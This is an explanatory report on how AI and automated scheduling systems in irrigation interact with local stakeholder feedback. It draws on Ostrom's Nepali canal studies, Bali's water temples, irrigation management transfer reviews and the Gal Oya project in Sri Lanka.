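# Local stakeholder feedback in AI systems that manage farming and water infrastructure

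## What these systems decide and who is affected

Irrigation canals carry water from a river or reservoir to farms, and someone has to decide how much each farm gets and when. For most of the past century, an engineer in a government office or a committee of farmers made those decisions. AI systems, meaning software that learns from data or searches for good plans, now do part of this work. They forecast, advise, draw up delivery schedules and move gates. Local stakeholder feedback is what the people affected by the results tell whoever runs the system. It can be a fact, such as that a canal bank leaks at night, or a preference, a complaint or a refusal.

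Irrigated farming accounts for almost 90 per cent of the world's water consumption and contributes to about 40 per cent of its crops, according to Frey and Pokharel (2026) in *Achieving long-term success in irrigation commons*. The typical irrigation project counted in *Irrigation Governance in Developing Countries* (2018) is in Asia, draws on rivers or reservoirs and grows cereals. The person whose water depends on a gate schedule is therefore most often an Asian grain farmer, though towns, fisheries and villages downstream also have a stake in the same water.

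### From the intake to the last field

Irrigation water comes from large works, such as dams, that also supply towns and industry. It flows through main canals that serve only farmland, then through smaller channels to the turnout, the gate where the shared network ends and a farm begins. From there it runs along the farmer's own ditches. In some places an irrigation agency, the government body that builds or runs a canal system, may control everything down to the turnout. In others a water user association, an organisation of farmers, runs the lower channels and sometimes the upper works too.

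At the reservoir, the decision is how much water to release, since water released in May is not available in August. Further down, the decision is whose turn it is to take water. Farmers at the head end, nearest the intake, can take so much that those at the tail end have too little. *Composing games into complex institutions* lists some ways Nepali communities have dealt with this, such as rotating access by season, crop, farmer or day of the week. Some employ a monitor, who receives a fixed fee or a share of the harvest, or keeps the fines.

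Someone must also clear silt from the canals and repair their banks. *Indigenous institutions as adaptive measures to environmental dynamics* describes how farmers in Lo-manthang, in the Upper Mustang region of Nepal, share the labour and materials in proportion to the water they receive. Upkeep has been worse in many government systems, where low fees left agencies short of money. Deliveries became unreliable, and farmers then had less reason to pay.

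The hardest decision is who gets less water in a drought, and old contracts often determine this. The Garwood canal system in Texas has a purchase agreement that requires its supplier, LCRA, to keep delivering water in droughts while it reduces or stops deliveries to other farms. The Texas Water Development Board notes that this happened in 2022 and 2023. Tomato News describes a grower in Fresno County, California, who had 5,000 acres to farm and a 20 per cent allocation from the federal Central Valley Project. The shortage mostly affected his annual row crops. Software could divide a shortage precisely among Garwood's neighbours, but it could not determine whether Garwood's exemption is fair.

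Technical settings can also distribute shortages. The choice between upstream and downstream control of canal gates, for example, is partly a choice about who bears the errors in water delivery. Under upstream control, each gate holds the water level above it steady and passes on the rest, so a shortfall at the intake tends to end up at the end of the canal. Under downstream control, each gate responds to the level below it, which allows a district to match its pumping from the river to demand (Texas Water Development Board, *Gate Automation*, 2004).

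### Forecasting, recommending, carrying out

An AI system can enter at any of these points, and it can leave more or less to people.

Forecasting systems leave the most for people to decide. Frey and Pokharel used survey records of 218 community irrigation systems in Nepal to try to predict their condition in 2013 from data 16 to 37 years older. Their best model for canals, a decision tree, was right about deterioration in 89 per cent of cases. But about 71 per cent of the canals had deteriorated, so always predicting deterioration would have been right about 71 per cent of the time. The test set was also small, with only a tenth of the systems, or some 22 canals. A repair fund might still use such predictions to choose where to send inspectors first.

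A recommending system proposes a plan. Bhaduri (2026), in *Smart water scheduling can save millions of cubic metres*, reports on a study from Chhattisgarh in central India that used linear programming, a method for finding the plan that maximises or minimises one quantity within a set of limits. The study fitted canal releases to crop needs and to a "75 per cent dependable" supply, roughly the volume that planners can count on in three years out of four. Such a schedule could save millions of cubic metres of water, but officials still have to adopt it and farmers have to irrigate at the planned times.

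In the Qingtongxia irrigation area in Ningxia, north-west China, an automated system carries out an operator's commands. *Modern intelligent technology helps breathe new life into Northwest China’s ancient Ningxia* (Qin, 2026), an article from the state newspaper People's Daily, describes an operator at a dispatch centre clicking a mouse, after which dozens of gates along a main canal adjusted within 30 minutes. On one canal in California's Solano Irrigation District, a real-time mathematical model controls the inflow and the gates itself, using sensor readings and customers' demand, according to ACWA's *Solano Irrigation District Puts Remote Technology to Work in Saving Water*. Morocco plans something similar on a much larger scale. In Béni Moussa, a district of 69,600 hectares with some equipment from the 1950s, a system of gates and software is meant to determine in real time how much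 water each part receives, according to *Des canaux des années 1950 vont être pilotés en temps réel* (2026) and Serdouni's *Kanalen uit jaren 50 worden slim in Marokko*.

Most of this automation does not need machine learning. *Backstepping-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Wide-Range Saint-Venant Canal Regulation* (2026) compares controllers that learn by trial and error with a conventional one derived from the equations of flow. When the canal started close to its target state, the conventional controller's error in water depth was about 150 times smaller than that of the best learning controller. Learned control of real gates is also still at an early stage. On the Danish west coast, staff operate the gates between a fjord and the sea by hand and can use their own judgement, while *Safe and Near-Optimal Gate Control* (2026) trains a controller in a simulation of the same gates. Whether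 the software uses learning matters less to the people on the canal than how much it decides without them.

### Two ways to run a shared canal

A canal is a common-pool resource because it is hard to keep people from using it, and one person's use leaves less for others. *Applying Elinor Ostrom’s Design Principles to Guide Co-Design in Health(care) Improvement* describes excluding users from such resources as costly but not impossible, and lists irrigation systems as examples along with forests, pastures and fisheries. The ecologist Garrett Hardin argued in 1968 that the users of such a resource will ruin it unless an outside authority regulates access or it becomes privately owned. *Exploring individual and organizational factors influencing cooperation in commons* recounts that argument and replies to it, including that people also want to share fairly and that they cooperate when they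 regard the rules as legitimate.

In practice, the outside authority is the irrigation agency. Irrigation agencies built most of the twentieth century's large projects. *Irrigation Governance in Developing Countries* reports that they rarely consulted farmers about design or maintenance. The Soviet Union went furthest, putting a single all-Union ministry in charge of the whole structure. *Adapting Agricultural Water Use to Climate Change in a Post-Soviet Context* puts the efficiency of the resulting systems in Kazakhstan at 50 to 60 per cent.

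Management by users is much older. The *muang fai* of northern Thailand, communal canals with their own regulations, go back 700 years, according to *Survey data of a traditional communal water irrigation system in Northern Thailand* (Mungsunti, Parton and colleagues, 2022). Since the 1980s, many governments have handed management of all or part of an irrigation system to its farmers, a reform known as management transfer. As a result, many canals now have an agency at the top and a farmers' association below.

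### The case for local control

The best-known argument for leaving decisions to local people comes from economics. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) argued that everyone plans, and that the dispute is over who should do it. He accepted that experts may have the best scientific knowledge, but pointed out that there is also knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place", which is scattered among many people and soon out of date. A central office receives this knowledge, if at all, as statistics, which lump together things that differ in place and quality. Because those differences may be crucial to the decision, Hayek concluded that the "man on the spot" should make it.

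People tend to forget that Hayek's case for local decisions depends on prices, because the man on the spot knows too little about everything else. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and users economise without needing to know why. Few canals have such a signal. Some places, including Chile, have markets in irrigation water, but fees are commonly low and don't reflect this week's reservoir level. A head-end farmer can therefore know the soil perfectly and not know that the reservoir is nearly empty. Hayek's case therefore seems to hold on a canal only if something else, perhaps a meeting or a forecast sent to a phone, replaces the price as a signal of scarcity.

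In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James C. Scott describes how officials remade land tenure, surnames and villages into forms they could record and monitor from the centre, a quality he called legibility. His own summary in Cato Unbound, *The Trouble with the View from Above* (2010), uses the example of German scientific forestry. Foresters counted timber but left out fodder, thatch, medicinal bark and nearly everything else that villagers took from the woods. They then replanted the forest to match the count, in straight rows of one species and one age. Yields were excellent for nearly a century, but then the soil became depleted, and disease and storms did far more damage than in a mixed wood. Levy (2010), in *Letters to the Editor*, distinguishes Scott from Hayek on the grounds that Scott's planners reshape society until they can know enough about it, rather than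 remaining ignorant.

Scott used the word *metis* for the practical knowledge that such schemes push aside. Programmable Mutter's *High Modernism made our world* quotes a definition of it as knowledge that comes only from long practice at similar but rarely identical tasks, such as getting water to flow over a particular field. This idea risks romanticising practical knowledge. Seabright's *The aestheticising vice* accuses Scott of a storyteller's bias against systematic textbook knowledge, a bias that people drop when their children fall ill. *Beyond the state and failed schemes*, by the anthropologist Tania Li, objects to the picture of an all-seeing state and points to the reformers, scientists and charities that also try to govern. Neither objection answers a narrower point about canals. If a system measures only flow at the gates, it will manage only that flow, and its plans will omit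 whatever else the water was doing.

Hayek and Scott explain why users might know better. Whether they can restrain one another is a separate matter, and there the main evidence is Elinor Ostrom's. She was a political scientist who, as Anderies and Janssen (2012), in *Elinor Ostrom (1933–2012)*, put it, challenged the assumption that communities could not find their own ways out of the commons dilemma. In *Governing the Commons* (1990) she set out eight design principles that effective user groups tend to share. The wording below follows *Indigenous Sundanese Leadership* and the health-care paper on Ostrom's principles, with a canal in mind:

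1. Clear boundaries: everyone knows which farms belong to the canal.
2. Rules that fit local conditions, with benefits in proportion to what each member contributes.
3. Collective choice: those who live under the rules can take part in changing them.
4. Monitoring, by members or by people who answer to them.
5. Graduated sanctions, small for a first offence. Lo-manthang has fixed fines and also a provision for forgiveness.
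6. Cheap, quick ways to settle disputes.
7. Outside authorities respect the group's right to make rules.
8. Nested tiers: field channels, branch canals and the whole system each have their own level of organisation.

In Frey and Pokharel's Nepali data, sanctions, collective choice and the right to organise were the principles most closely tied to performance. The right to organise is also the one that software can most easily undo. If a program computes irrigation turns from an objective that an engineer fixed at installation, farmers may keep their boundaries, monitors and meetings but have no rule left to change.

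### The case for central control

A village can follow its own rules and still leave the next village without water. Somebody has to look at the whole river basin, because no single group of users feels the full effect of the water it takes. Even good rules may not be enough. According to *The role and interplay of institutions in water governance*, irrigators in Ethiopia's Central Rift Valley flooded their fields even though both the government's rules and the elders' customs discouraged overuse. This is evidence against relying on custom, but the formal rules failed just as clearly.

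Technical staff run the daily operations of large irrigation systems, and *Irrigation Governance in Developing Countries* observes that farmers who receive satisfactory service mostly limit their involvement to complaints and formal meetings. Expecting more of them may be unrealistic. But the same review also repeats Ostrom's finding that project engineers often overestimated the irrigated area and yields and systematically underestimated running costs.

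A central authority can also protect weak groups against elite capture, the diversion of benefits or decisions to locally powerful people. Part of this argument comes from Scott, who wrote that local elites actively kept their societies opaque to the state and that an outsider who depends on a single "local tracker" can be manipulated by that person. An AI system that learns about a district from whichever people answer its calls can be manipulated in the same way.

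Does AI itself shift the balance? Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, think it favours the centre. Their model has a headquarters and two local managers, each of whom can put effort into an asset such as a shop. Two numbers drive the result. The first, λ, is how much more a manager's effort yields when headquarters directs both assets together; the second, α, is the share of the effort's value that the manager can realise alone. Under central ownership the effort brings the manager a return of λ/6 from working with headquarters. Under local ownership it brings 1/6 from the same source plus α/2 from the option of going it alone. The first beats the second when

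λ > 1 + 3α,

and in the model that is enough for central ownership to produce more in total. If α is one half, coordination has to multiply the value of effort by more than 2.5. If local knowledge cannot leave the manager's head, however, the gains from coordination disappear and local ownership wins. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect AI to turn much of that knowledge into data that can travel, and to let headquarters handle more assets at once. Take ten local units that can achieve nothing alone (α = 0). A headquarters that can process five of them needs λ above 2, and one that can process all ten needs only λ above 1.

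Canals look like a strong case for central control on these terms, because gates on one canal depend heavily on one another, and a tail-end association can do little with its channel if nobody upstream releases water. But the model is about firms, so applying it to canals is an inference. It also adds up total output and does not account for who receives it, which is most of what canal users argue about. Some local knowledge may also be hard to pass on. A sensor can detect a leaking bank, but it is harder to see how one would detect that two families on the same turnout are not on speaking terms. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig name rare situations with little data as a limit, along with laws and people's wish to keep humans in charge of some decisions.

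Goldfarb replies in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization* that AI could instead decentralize decisions, because much unwritten know-how sits at headquarters and AI could spread it to people elsewhere. In irrigation, a farmers' association would then have the forecasts and scheduling tools that only an agency's engineers used to have. Both centralization and decentralization seem possible with the same software. Who owns it and who may change its settings probably matter more than how well it predicts.

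### Four degrees of influence

"Participation" can mean anything from sending a text message to holding a veto. The standard classification is Sherry Arnstein's 1969 "ladder of citizen participation", which has eight rungs. Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025) summarise it and apply it to AI in *Position*. The bottom rungs, manipulation and therapy, give people no influence. Arnstein calls the next three, informing, consultation and placation, tokenism because the powerful can still ignore what they hear. The top rungs are partnership, delegated power and citizen control. Mushkani and colleagues report that AI development usually leaves users at informing or consultation at best.

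Suppose that every Sunday a program sets the times when twelve farm gates on a branch canal will open in the coming week.

The farmers are *informed* if each gets a message with their watering hours. This helps them hire labour and be in the field on time, but they cannot change the schedule. They are *consulted* if they can enter when they need water and what they know about the channel before the program runs, though the operator may disregard it. They *decide* if their association sets the rule, for example that the tail end goes first in a dry week or that no farm gets less than four hours, and the program only fills in the timetable. They can *refuse* if the operator must keep the old rotation until they agree to replace it with the program.

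The power to refuse a plan is separate from the power to help decide it. A minority of farmers at the tail end of a canal can vote on a plan, lose, and have no way to stop it, while a village can hold a veto over a schedule it had no part in drafting. Refusal is also awkward on a shared canal, because one farmer's refusal binds all the others. An arrangement for consent, meaning permission that the people affected can withhold, must therefore specify whether an individual or a group holds the veto and what happens by default. The best-known legal form is free, prior and informed consent, the standard associated with Indigenous peoples' rights.

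The University of Arizona's *Alum develops Yuma's water-saving system* (2026) describes how the Bard Water District, near Yuma, takes customers' requests online and opens the gates remotely to deliver the amounts they asked for. Farmers there decide what to order, which is different from setting the rule for a week when orders exceed supply. In Idaho, FMID (2026), an irrigation district, reports that it automated six control structures in partnership with four canal companies, for 52,761 acres of cropland. The partnership gives the companies influence, but how much of it reaches a single irrigator depends on how each company governs itself.

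When dozens of gates can move within half an hour, an association cannot meet about each movement. Any influence beyond being informed must therefore come through the rules and limits that the program works within, and through the power to switch it off.

### What kinds of evidence exist

Few studies directly test participation in an AI-run irrigation system. The survey *AI for a Planet Under Pressure* (Galaz, Schewenius and colleagues, 2025) draws on more than 8,500 publications and has chapters on freshwater and collective decisions, but it treats AI as a tool for researchers and sets direct applications aside. Most evidence on participation comes from canals and farm projects without AI.

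Some of the evidence comes from field comparisons between canals run by farmers and canals run by agencies. These can show that user control and good performance go together, but cannot easily show that one causes the other, because villages that organise well may differ in other ways. Frey and Pokharel therefore claim prediction, not causation. Other studies follow irrigation systems through a change of management under reform programmes, but governments choose where the reforms begin, and the records are poor. A review of 230 case studies, cited in *Irrigation Governance in Developing Countries*, was inconclusive about whether management transfer had succeeded or failed. Randomised experiments address the problem of causation by assigning methods of participation by lot, but their findings apply to the project and period studied, and often concern services quite different from canal water.

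Evidence about the software comes from simulations, accounts of systems in use, and laws and contracts. Simulations show what a plan would do if the model of the canal is right and people behave as it assumes. Accounts of systems in use show that the gates move, but they often come from the operator, the supplier or a state newspaper and seldom include the views of farmers at the tail end of the canal. Laws and contracts establish what people may demand, which can be much more than they get.

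How far the older findings apply to automated systems has to be judged case by case. Findings about motives probably apply best, because a farmer's reasons for reporting or hiding a leak, or a powerful family's reasons for wanting a seat on the committee, do not depend much on who or what draws up the schedule. Findings that rely on people watching one another at the gate are less certain to apply, since automation may remove the gatekeeper, who was also the person everyone complained to.

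## Farmer-run, agency-run and transferred irrigation compared

### Nepal's farmers and its irrigation department

Nepal is a good place to compare farmer-run and agency-run irrigation because farmers and the government's Department of Irrigation each run many canals there. The main comparison grew out of a 1989 assignment from the American aid agency USAID, which sent Ostrom and two colleagues to evaluate Nepal's decentralisation programme. Ostrom recalls in *How Farmer Managed Irrigation Systems Build Social Capital* that the programme was highly centralised in practice and that merely criticising it would have done little good, so the team compared canals instead.

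The researchers entered 135 existing case studies into a common database and found that many lacked key facts. They then visited 80 canal systems to fill the gaps, check the earlier entries and add new cases. With later additions from Nepal's Institute of Agriculture and Animal Science, the database held 231 systems, 183 of them farmer-run and 48 agency-run. Adequate water reached the tail end predictably in 53 per cent of the farmer-run systems and 11 per cent of the agency-run ones. The farmer-run systems also tended to be in better repair for their type, lose less water before the tail end and grow more crops a year on the same land. Their equipment was simpler than that of the agency-run systems, most of which had steel gates and cement linings.

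Regmi's *Self-Governance in Farmer-Managed Irrigation Systems in Nepal* summarises a related study by Wai Fung Lam, who found the same advantage. Lam also found that farmers who ran their own canals followed the rules more often and trusted one another nearly twice as much. That trust may be a result of a regular water supply as well as a cause of it.

John Ambler of the Ford Foundation, which supported the fieldwork, objected that size might explain the gap between farmer-run and agency-run systems. Large canals are harder to share fairly whoever runs them, and the farmer-run canals in the early sample tended to be small. In response, the team added larger farmer-run systems and smaller agency-run ones so that it could compare more medium-sized canals. The new cases strengthened the earlier pattern, and the gap remained after statistical controls for size, slope and other physical features.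 An earlier round of the work, by Shivakoti and Ostrom (1993), had compared 127 systems across Nepal's three main kinds of terrain.

Controls of this kind cannot show why a given canal ended up with farmers or with the government. Villages that built a canal and kept it going for generations must have been fairly good at cooperating, and those that failed may have left nothing to survey. Ostrom acknowledged that some farmer-run systems had failed totally and that others had broken down after long success. If another farmer-run canal had failed and disappeared for every one in the database, the share with reliable water at the tail end would fall from 53 to about 26 per cent, which is still more than twice the agency figure. Missing failures are therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap.

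Location is harder to rule out. Regmi's fieldwork in Chitwan compared farmer-run canals on two kinds of river. The rivers that flow east to west are gentle and run all year, while those that flow north to south are steep and seasonal and change course. Canals on the gentle rivers had better structures and higher productivity, yet farmers on the difficult rivers followed their rules more closely. Performance therefore depends partly on the river. If the government tended to build where villagers had found the job too hard, some of the difference between agency-run and farmer-run canals is due to terrain rather than management. Statistical controls would correct for this only if they captured the flow of each river. The first 135 cases also came from published work and researchers' files, and researchers may have preferred to write up impressive farmer-run canals.

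Farmer management probably helps fields at the tail end of a canal, but the 42-percentage-point difference may well overstate how much. Nearly half of the farmer-run systems still failed to get reliable water to their last fields, and most of the canals in Frey and Pokharel's later data deteriorated.

### Why a better dam hurt the tail end

Surprisingly, systems in the Nepali data with permanent headworks, the structures that divert river water into a canal, performed worse than systems with temporary ones. The permanent headworks were made of cement and steel, while farmers built the temporary ones from materials such as mud and wood. Ostrom attributes the difference in performance to bargaining rather than engineering.

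A temporary dam needs frequent rebuilding, often every spring. The head-end farmers usually can't supply all the labour, so they need help from the tail-end farmers. All the farmers on the canal therefore meet each year and decide at the same time how much each of them works and how much water each gets. Suppose the dam takes 300 days of work and ten households at the head end can spare 20 days each. The ten households at the tail end can supply the remaining 100 days, but they can refuse to until the head-end households agree to a rotation that sends them water.

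Then an agency or a foreign donor builds permanent headworks without finding out what water rights the farmers already have, and assumes that the farmers will work out the distribution among themselves. If the new dam needs only 40 days of work a year, the head-end households can do it alone in four days each. They can now soak their own fields thoroughly before letting any water past, because they no longer need the tail-end households' labour. The tail end suffers most outside the monsoon, when water is short, and the system as a whole produces less. Water fees could have given the tail-end households bargaining power in place of labour, but the authorities did not collect the fees uniformly or spend them on the canals whose users had paid them.

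Ostrom offered this as a likely but unproven explanation. In its favour, the researchers consistently found that farmers at the head and tail shared water more equally where upkeep took a lot of labour. However, agencies and donors provide most permanent headworks in Nepal, so the headworks finding may partly reflect the effect of agency management.

Systems with fully lined canals, by contrast, performed well. Ostrom's explanation is that less water escapes on the way, so more reaches the tail end. But lining presumably also reduces the labour of upkeep, so by the bargaining account it should weaken the position of tail-end farmers too. The two findings are compatible if the water saved is worth more to these farmers than the bargaining power they lose, but nobody seems to have measured the two effects separately.

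Regmi describes a project at Chiregad in western Nepal that included both kinds of improvement, but water supply still became less reliable. With American funding, the Department of Irrigation built permanent headworks and cement-lined canals in an area where farmers already ran five canal systems of their own. It appointed a new users' committee that included none of those systems' water managers. All five villages had received adequate water before the project, but only three received it consistently afterwards.

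Ostrom argued that engineers should first find out what rights and duties the farmers have and how they plan to manage the new works. She thought the link between modern headworks and poor performance could then be reversed. Automated gates could do the same damage as permanent headworks, because they too remove work that gave some people a say. This is an inference, since the Nepali canals had no automated gates. If it is right, a tail-end association would need something else to bargain with, such as fees that pay for its own canal and that it may withhold when water does not arrive.

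### Participation in 121 rural water projects

The Nepali data compare one kind of manager with another. In *Does Participation Improve Performance?*, Isham, Narayan and Pritchett (1995) asked more generally whether a project does better when its intended users participate more. From data on 121 rural water supply projects, they concluded that greater participation directly caused better results.

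Their main difficulty was measuring participation, which has no natural unit, so somebody has to read about a project and judge how much there was. Isham and colleagues turned these judgements into a cardinal scale, on which a step from 2 to 3 counts as much as one from 5 to 6, and then tested whether projects with higher scores had better outcomes. An earlier version, *Does participation improve project performance* (Isham, Narayan and Pritchett, 1994), sets out a sceptic's objections to this approach.

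The first complaint is that the scores are opinions, but Isham and colleagues replied that subjective ratings can still be reliable enough for statistical analysis. A more specific worry is the halo effect, in which knowing one thing about a project affects how a rater judges another. A rater who knows that the taps still work may remember the village meetings as livelier than they were. Isham and colleagues looked for this effect and found no sign that it strongly inflated the effect of participation.

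Reverse causation is the more serious problem. People may participate because a project is already going well. Isham and colleagues used the timing of events within projects and the written case histories to argue that participation came first. They also used instrumental variables, which are factors that affect results only by changing how much people participate. If projects that had more participation because of such a factor also had better results, participation must have improved the results. The method depends on the factor having no other effect on results. A donor that insists on participation, for example, might also hire better engineers, which would improve its projects too.

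The 1994 version limited its conclusion to the rural water supply projects in its sample. These projects mostly supply drinking water, and neighbours largely want the same thing from them, a source that works. On a canal, more participation by head-end farmers can mean less water for farmers at the tail end. The study is therefore decent evidence that involving users improves a shared service, but weaker evidence about how their involvement affects the division of scarce water.

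### Rice, pests and temples in Bali

Rice farmers on the Indonesian island of Bali had to control pests as well as divide water. They belong to irrigation associations called subaks, which coordinate their planting through a network of water temples. Lansing and Miller (2004), in *Cooperation, Games, and Ecological Feedback*, describe a group of ten subaks that share 350 hectares of terraces below a weir called Manuaba. Once a year, their representatives meet at a temple that stands for the whole system and decide on a cropping pattern.

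Choosing when to plant is difficult because pest control and water sharing call for opposite schedules. If all the fields in a large area lie fallow at the same time, insects and rats have nowhere to live and their numbers collapse. In field data, pest losses were around 1 per cent after synchronised harvests and 50 per cent or more under continual cropping. But rice needs the most water at the start, to soak the dry field, so there may not be enough if everyone plants together.

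Lansing and Miller reduce this to a game between two farmers, one upstream and one downstream, who each choose one of two planting dates. If they choose the same date, the upstream farmer takes the water first and the downstream farmer loses a share δ of the crop. If they choose different dates, pests move between the fields and both farmers lose a share ρ. In each cell below, the upstream farmer's harvest comes first, and 1 is a full crop.

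| | Downstream plants on date A | Downstream plants on date B |
|---|---|---|
| **Upstream plants on date A** | 1, 1 − δ | 1 − ρ, 1 − ρ |
| **Upstream plants on date B** | 1 − ρ, 1 − ρ | 1, 1 − δ |

The upstream farmer never runs short of water and so always wants to plant together. The downstream farmer wants to plant together only if the loss from pests, ρ, is at least as large as the loss from water shortage, δ. If ρ = 0.5 and δ = 0.3, both farmers prefer a common date and need only agree on which one. Their joint harvest is then 2 − δ, or 1.7. If each instead picked a date by tossing a coin, the joint harvest would average 2 − δ/2 − ρ, or 1.35. A temple can set the date without any power to punish, because neither farmer gains by ignoring it.

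If pests are milder, with ρ = 0.3 and δ = 0.4, a common date still gives a larger joint harvest than random dates, 1.6 against 1.5, but the downstream farmer would rather lose 0.3 to pests than 0.4 to drought. The upstream farmer can change that preference by passing on some water. If the upstream farmer accepts a loss of 0.12 and the downstream loss falls to 0.28, both do better than they would at random dates. In this model, the upstream farmer shares water because he needs the downstream farmer to keep to the common date, much as head-end farmers in Nepal needed labour from the tail end. When Lansing's team asked 150 farmers whether pests or water shortage was worse, those upstream were about evenly divided, while almost all those in the middle and downstream said water shortage.

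In the 1970s the Indonesian authorities ended joint scheduling. New rice varieties were expected to produce larger and faster harvests, and on the advice of consultants from the Asian Development Bank, the government required farmers to grow two or three crops a year. *Relating traditional and academic ecological knowledge* adds that a new cycle had to start immediately after each harvest, with heavy use of fertiliser and pesticide. By 1977 the new varieties covered 70 per cent of the terraces in south-central Bali, and farmers had abandoned the temples' schedules.

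District offices soon reported chaos in the water schedules and a surge in pests. A virus attacked the rice variety that resisted the brown planthopper, and a fungus attacked its virus-resistant replacement. Output dropped sharply between 1982 and 1985, and in some places pests destroyed nearly the whole crop. Officials had dismissed the temples as a "rice cult", but by the mid-1980s they had begun to recognise what the temples did.

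Lansing and the ecologist James Kremer built a computer simulation to test whether the subaks could have arrived at such schedules without a central planner. The model covers 172 subaks on two rivers and calculates rainfall, river flow, crop growth and the spread of pests. Each subak's only rule is to compare its harvest at the end of the year with those of its four nearest neighbours and copy the cropping pattern of whichever did best. Over many hundreds of runs, the subaks settled within ten simulated years into a stable arrangement that matched the temples' actual pattern. The model's predicted yields correlated at about 0.90 with real yields over two harvests in 1989. When the researchers set pest damage low, the large blocks of coordinated fields broke up into small patches.

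The model's good fit does not prove that the temples arose in this way. *Coordination in irrigation systems* (2006), a re-analysis of the same model, found that the subaks' ability to organise themselves was sensitive to how the pests behave and how the farmers decide. The history is also disputed. Schulte Nordholt (2010), in *Dams and Dynasty, and the Colonial Transformation of Balinese Irrigation Management*, draws on research in the archives and villages of the former kingdom of Mengwi to argue that large irrigation works there depended largely on the ruling dynasty. Hauser-Schäublin (2012), in *Comment on Lansing/de Vet's paper*, accuses Lansing of choosing sources to fit his theory, wrongly leaving out the lords, and ignoring other explanations for the pests. One obvious alternative explanation is the pesticides that came with the new rice, which would also have killed the insects that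 eat pests. *Re-examining balinese subaks through the lens of cultural multilevel selection* finds the evidence for self-organisation compelling but shows that the system could also have developed under kings who allocated water and settled disputes.

The critics' arguments weaken Bali as an example of village democracy more than they weaken the case for coordination. Whether farmers or lords first set the schedules, the schedules helped control pests. The planners of the 1970s did not know this, and they left pests out of their calculations when they tried to increase the number of harvests a year. A scheduling program with the same aim and omission would presumably make the same recommendation. If someone had asked upstream farmers why they left their fields idle at the same time, the farmers would have mentioned pests.

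### Handing canals over

By the 1980s and 1990s, the success of farmer-run canals had become an argument for turning government canals over to their users. More than 50 countries have adopted some form of management transfer or participatory management. The International Water Management Institute (IWMI) reviewed the results in Asia. IWMI's *Cooperation by water users* reports that the reviewers scored each of 108 case studies from 20 countries on a combination of nine measures of outcome and impact. They rated 42 as successful, and the other 66 showed no overall improvement after the handover.

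Those figures give a success rate of 39 per cent, but the studies behind them are weak. Researchers compared the canal both with its own past and with canals that had not been transferred in only about 14 per cent of cases, or some 15. Either comparison alone can mislead, because harvests may rise after a transfer thanks to two years of good rain, and transferred canals may do better than others because the government transferred the best ones first. With both comparisons, researchers can check whether the transferred canals improved more than the others over the same years, which comes much closer to measuring the effect of the transfer.

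Most of the successful transfers were in East Asia, specifically in China, where strong policies and incentive schemes supported the handover. Nearly all were on canal systems where farmers grew crops other than rice, earned more and needed precise control of water. In South Asia, it helped if a non-governmental organisation supported the farmers through the handover. The reviewers thought these conditions difficult and costly, if not impossible, to reproduce elsewhere.

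A wider search did not produce firmer results. Senanayake, Mukherji and Giordano (2015), in *Re-visiting what we know about Irrigation Management Transfer*, looked for every impact assessment published since 1994 on Asia, Africa and Latin America. They found 230 case studies of 181 separate reforms and judged the methods weak or very weak in almost all of them. The cases were not representative, and it was often unclear what counted as success. Senanayake and colleagues therefore questioned any overall verdict on transfer. The evidence is too weak to show whether transfer works or fails.

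More recent work has not filled the gap. *Coastal and terrestrial water sector interventions in developing countries* (Ategeka, Konci and colleagues, 2024), a review for the Green Climate Fund's evaluation unit, combined 40 studies of six kinds of water project. It found good results for water-saving irrigation equipment and whole-watershed management. For water users' organisations, however, it assessed only the effect on income, and an association can raise average income without getting any water to the tail end.

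### What success took at Gal Oya

The best-documented success is at Gal Oya in south-eastern Sri Lanka, where the government settled farmers around a new reservoir in the 1950s. By the late 1970s its largest division, the Left Bank, irrigated about 65,000 acres and was working badly. Staff measured and controlled the water at only seven points. Some channels had not been cleaned for 20 years, and the lower third of the area hardly ever received water in the dry season. Farmers stole water from one another, and there had been murders over it. The upstream settlers were mostly Sinhalese and many of those downstream were Tamil, while violence between the two groups was growing elsewhere in the country.

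USAID and the Sri Lankan government funded a project that repaired the canals and, from 1981, also organised the farmers. Uphoff and Wijayaratna, who helped run the programme, describe it in *Demonstrated Benefits from Social Capital*. Young organisers moved to the villages and began with the 10 to 20 farmers who shared a single field channel. Each group worked informally until its members felt ready to choose a representative, which they did by consensus because they feared that a vote would split them into factions. The representatives then formed councils for the larger canals. A project committee at the top included both officials and farmers, and the farmers eventually had a majority on it.

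The first season began with the reservoir a quarter full, and the programme's planners considered postponing it. The farmers cleaned the channels so that water moved faster and less of it seeped away. They then took turns, so that one strong flow went to each field instead of a trickle to all. On Uphoff and Wijayaratna's calculation, they also gave about a sixth of their allocation to channels further down that needed it more, which sometimes meant Sinhalese farmers giving water to Tamils. Dry-season water use fell from 8 or 9 acre-feet per acre before the project to about 5 by 1985. (An acre-foot covers an acre to a depth of one foot.)

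The 1997 dry season bears most directly on forecasting. Before it began, the Irrigation Department announced that the reservoir held too little water to grow rice. After protests it agreed to 15,000 acres of less thirsty crops and 2,000 acres of rice. A young part-time farmer then obtained the department's records of past seasons and noticed that its estimate left out the water that would flow into the reservoir during the season. The farmers' representatives took this to senior officials, and the department relented on condition that it would release no more than the 60,000 acre-feet already promised and would accept no blame if the crop failed. The farmers decided to share the water equally across the whole Left Bank and, by their own account, planted rice on all 60,000 acres. They harvested everything they planted, and those interviewed reported yields about 10 per cent above the district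 average.

Uphoff and Wijayaratna credit the farmers' organisation, and rotation on that scale would have been hard without it. But the department released 98,714 acre-feet, almost two-thirds more than it had promised, and rainfall was somewhat above average. If the original forecast had been right, sharing the water equally might have been disastrous for everyone. Even with the extra water, the release came to about 1.6 acre-feet per acre, less than half the national norm, if the farmers' figure for the planted area is correct. The farmer who corrected the forecast used official data rather than local lore. He needed access to the records and a meeting that could overrule the engineers. An AI forecast of reservoir levels would need to be open to the same kind of challenge, and an association would need someone able to understand it.

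Organising the farmers was cheap, taking between 5 and 10 per cent of the project's budget. In *Impact Assessment of Rehabilitation Intervention in the Gal Oya Left Bank*, Amarasinghe, Sakthivadivel and Murray-Rust (1998) used a statistical method that follows a measure over time to separate the project's effects from outside changes. According to Uphoff and Wijayaratna, the three researchers attributed about half of the gain in productivity to the farmers' organisations.

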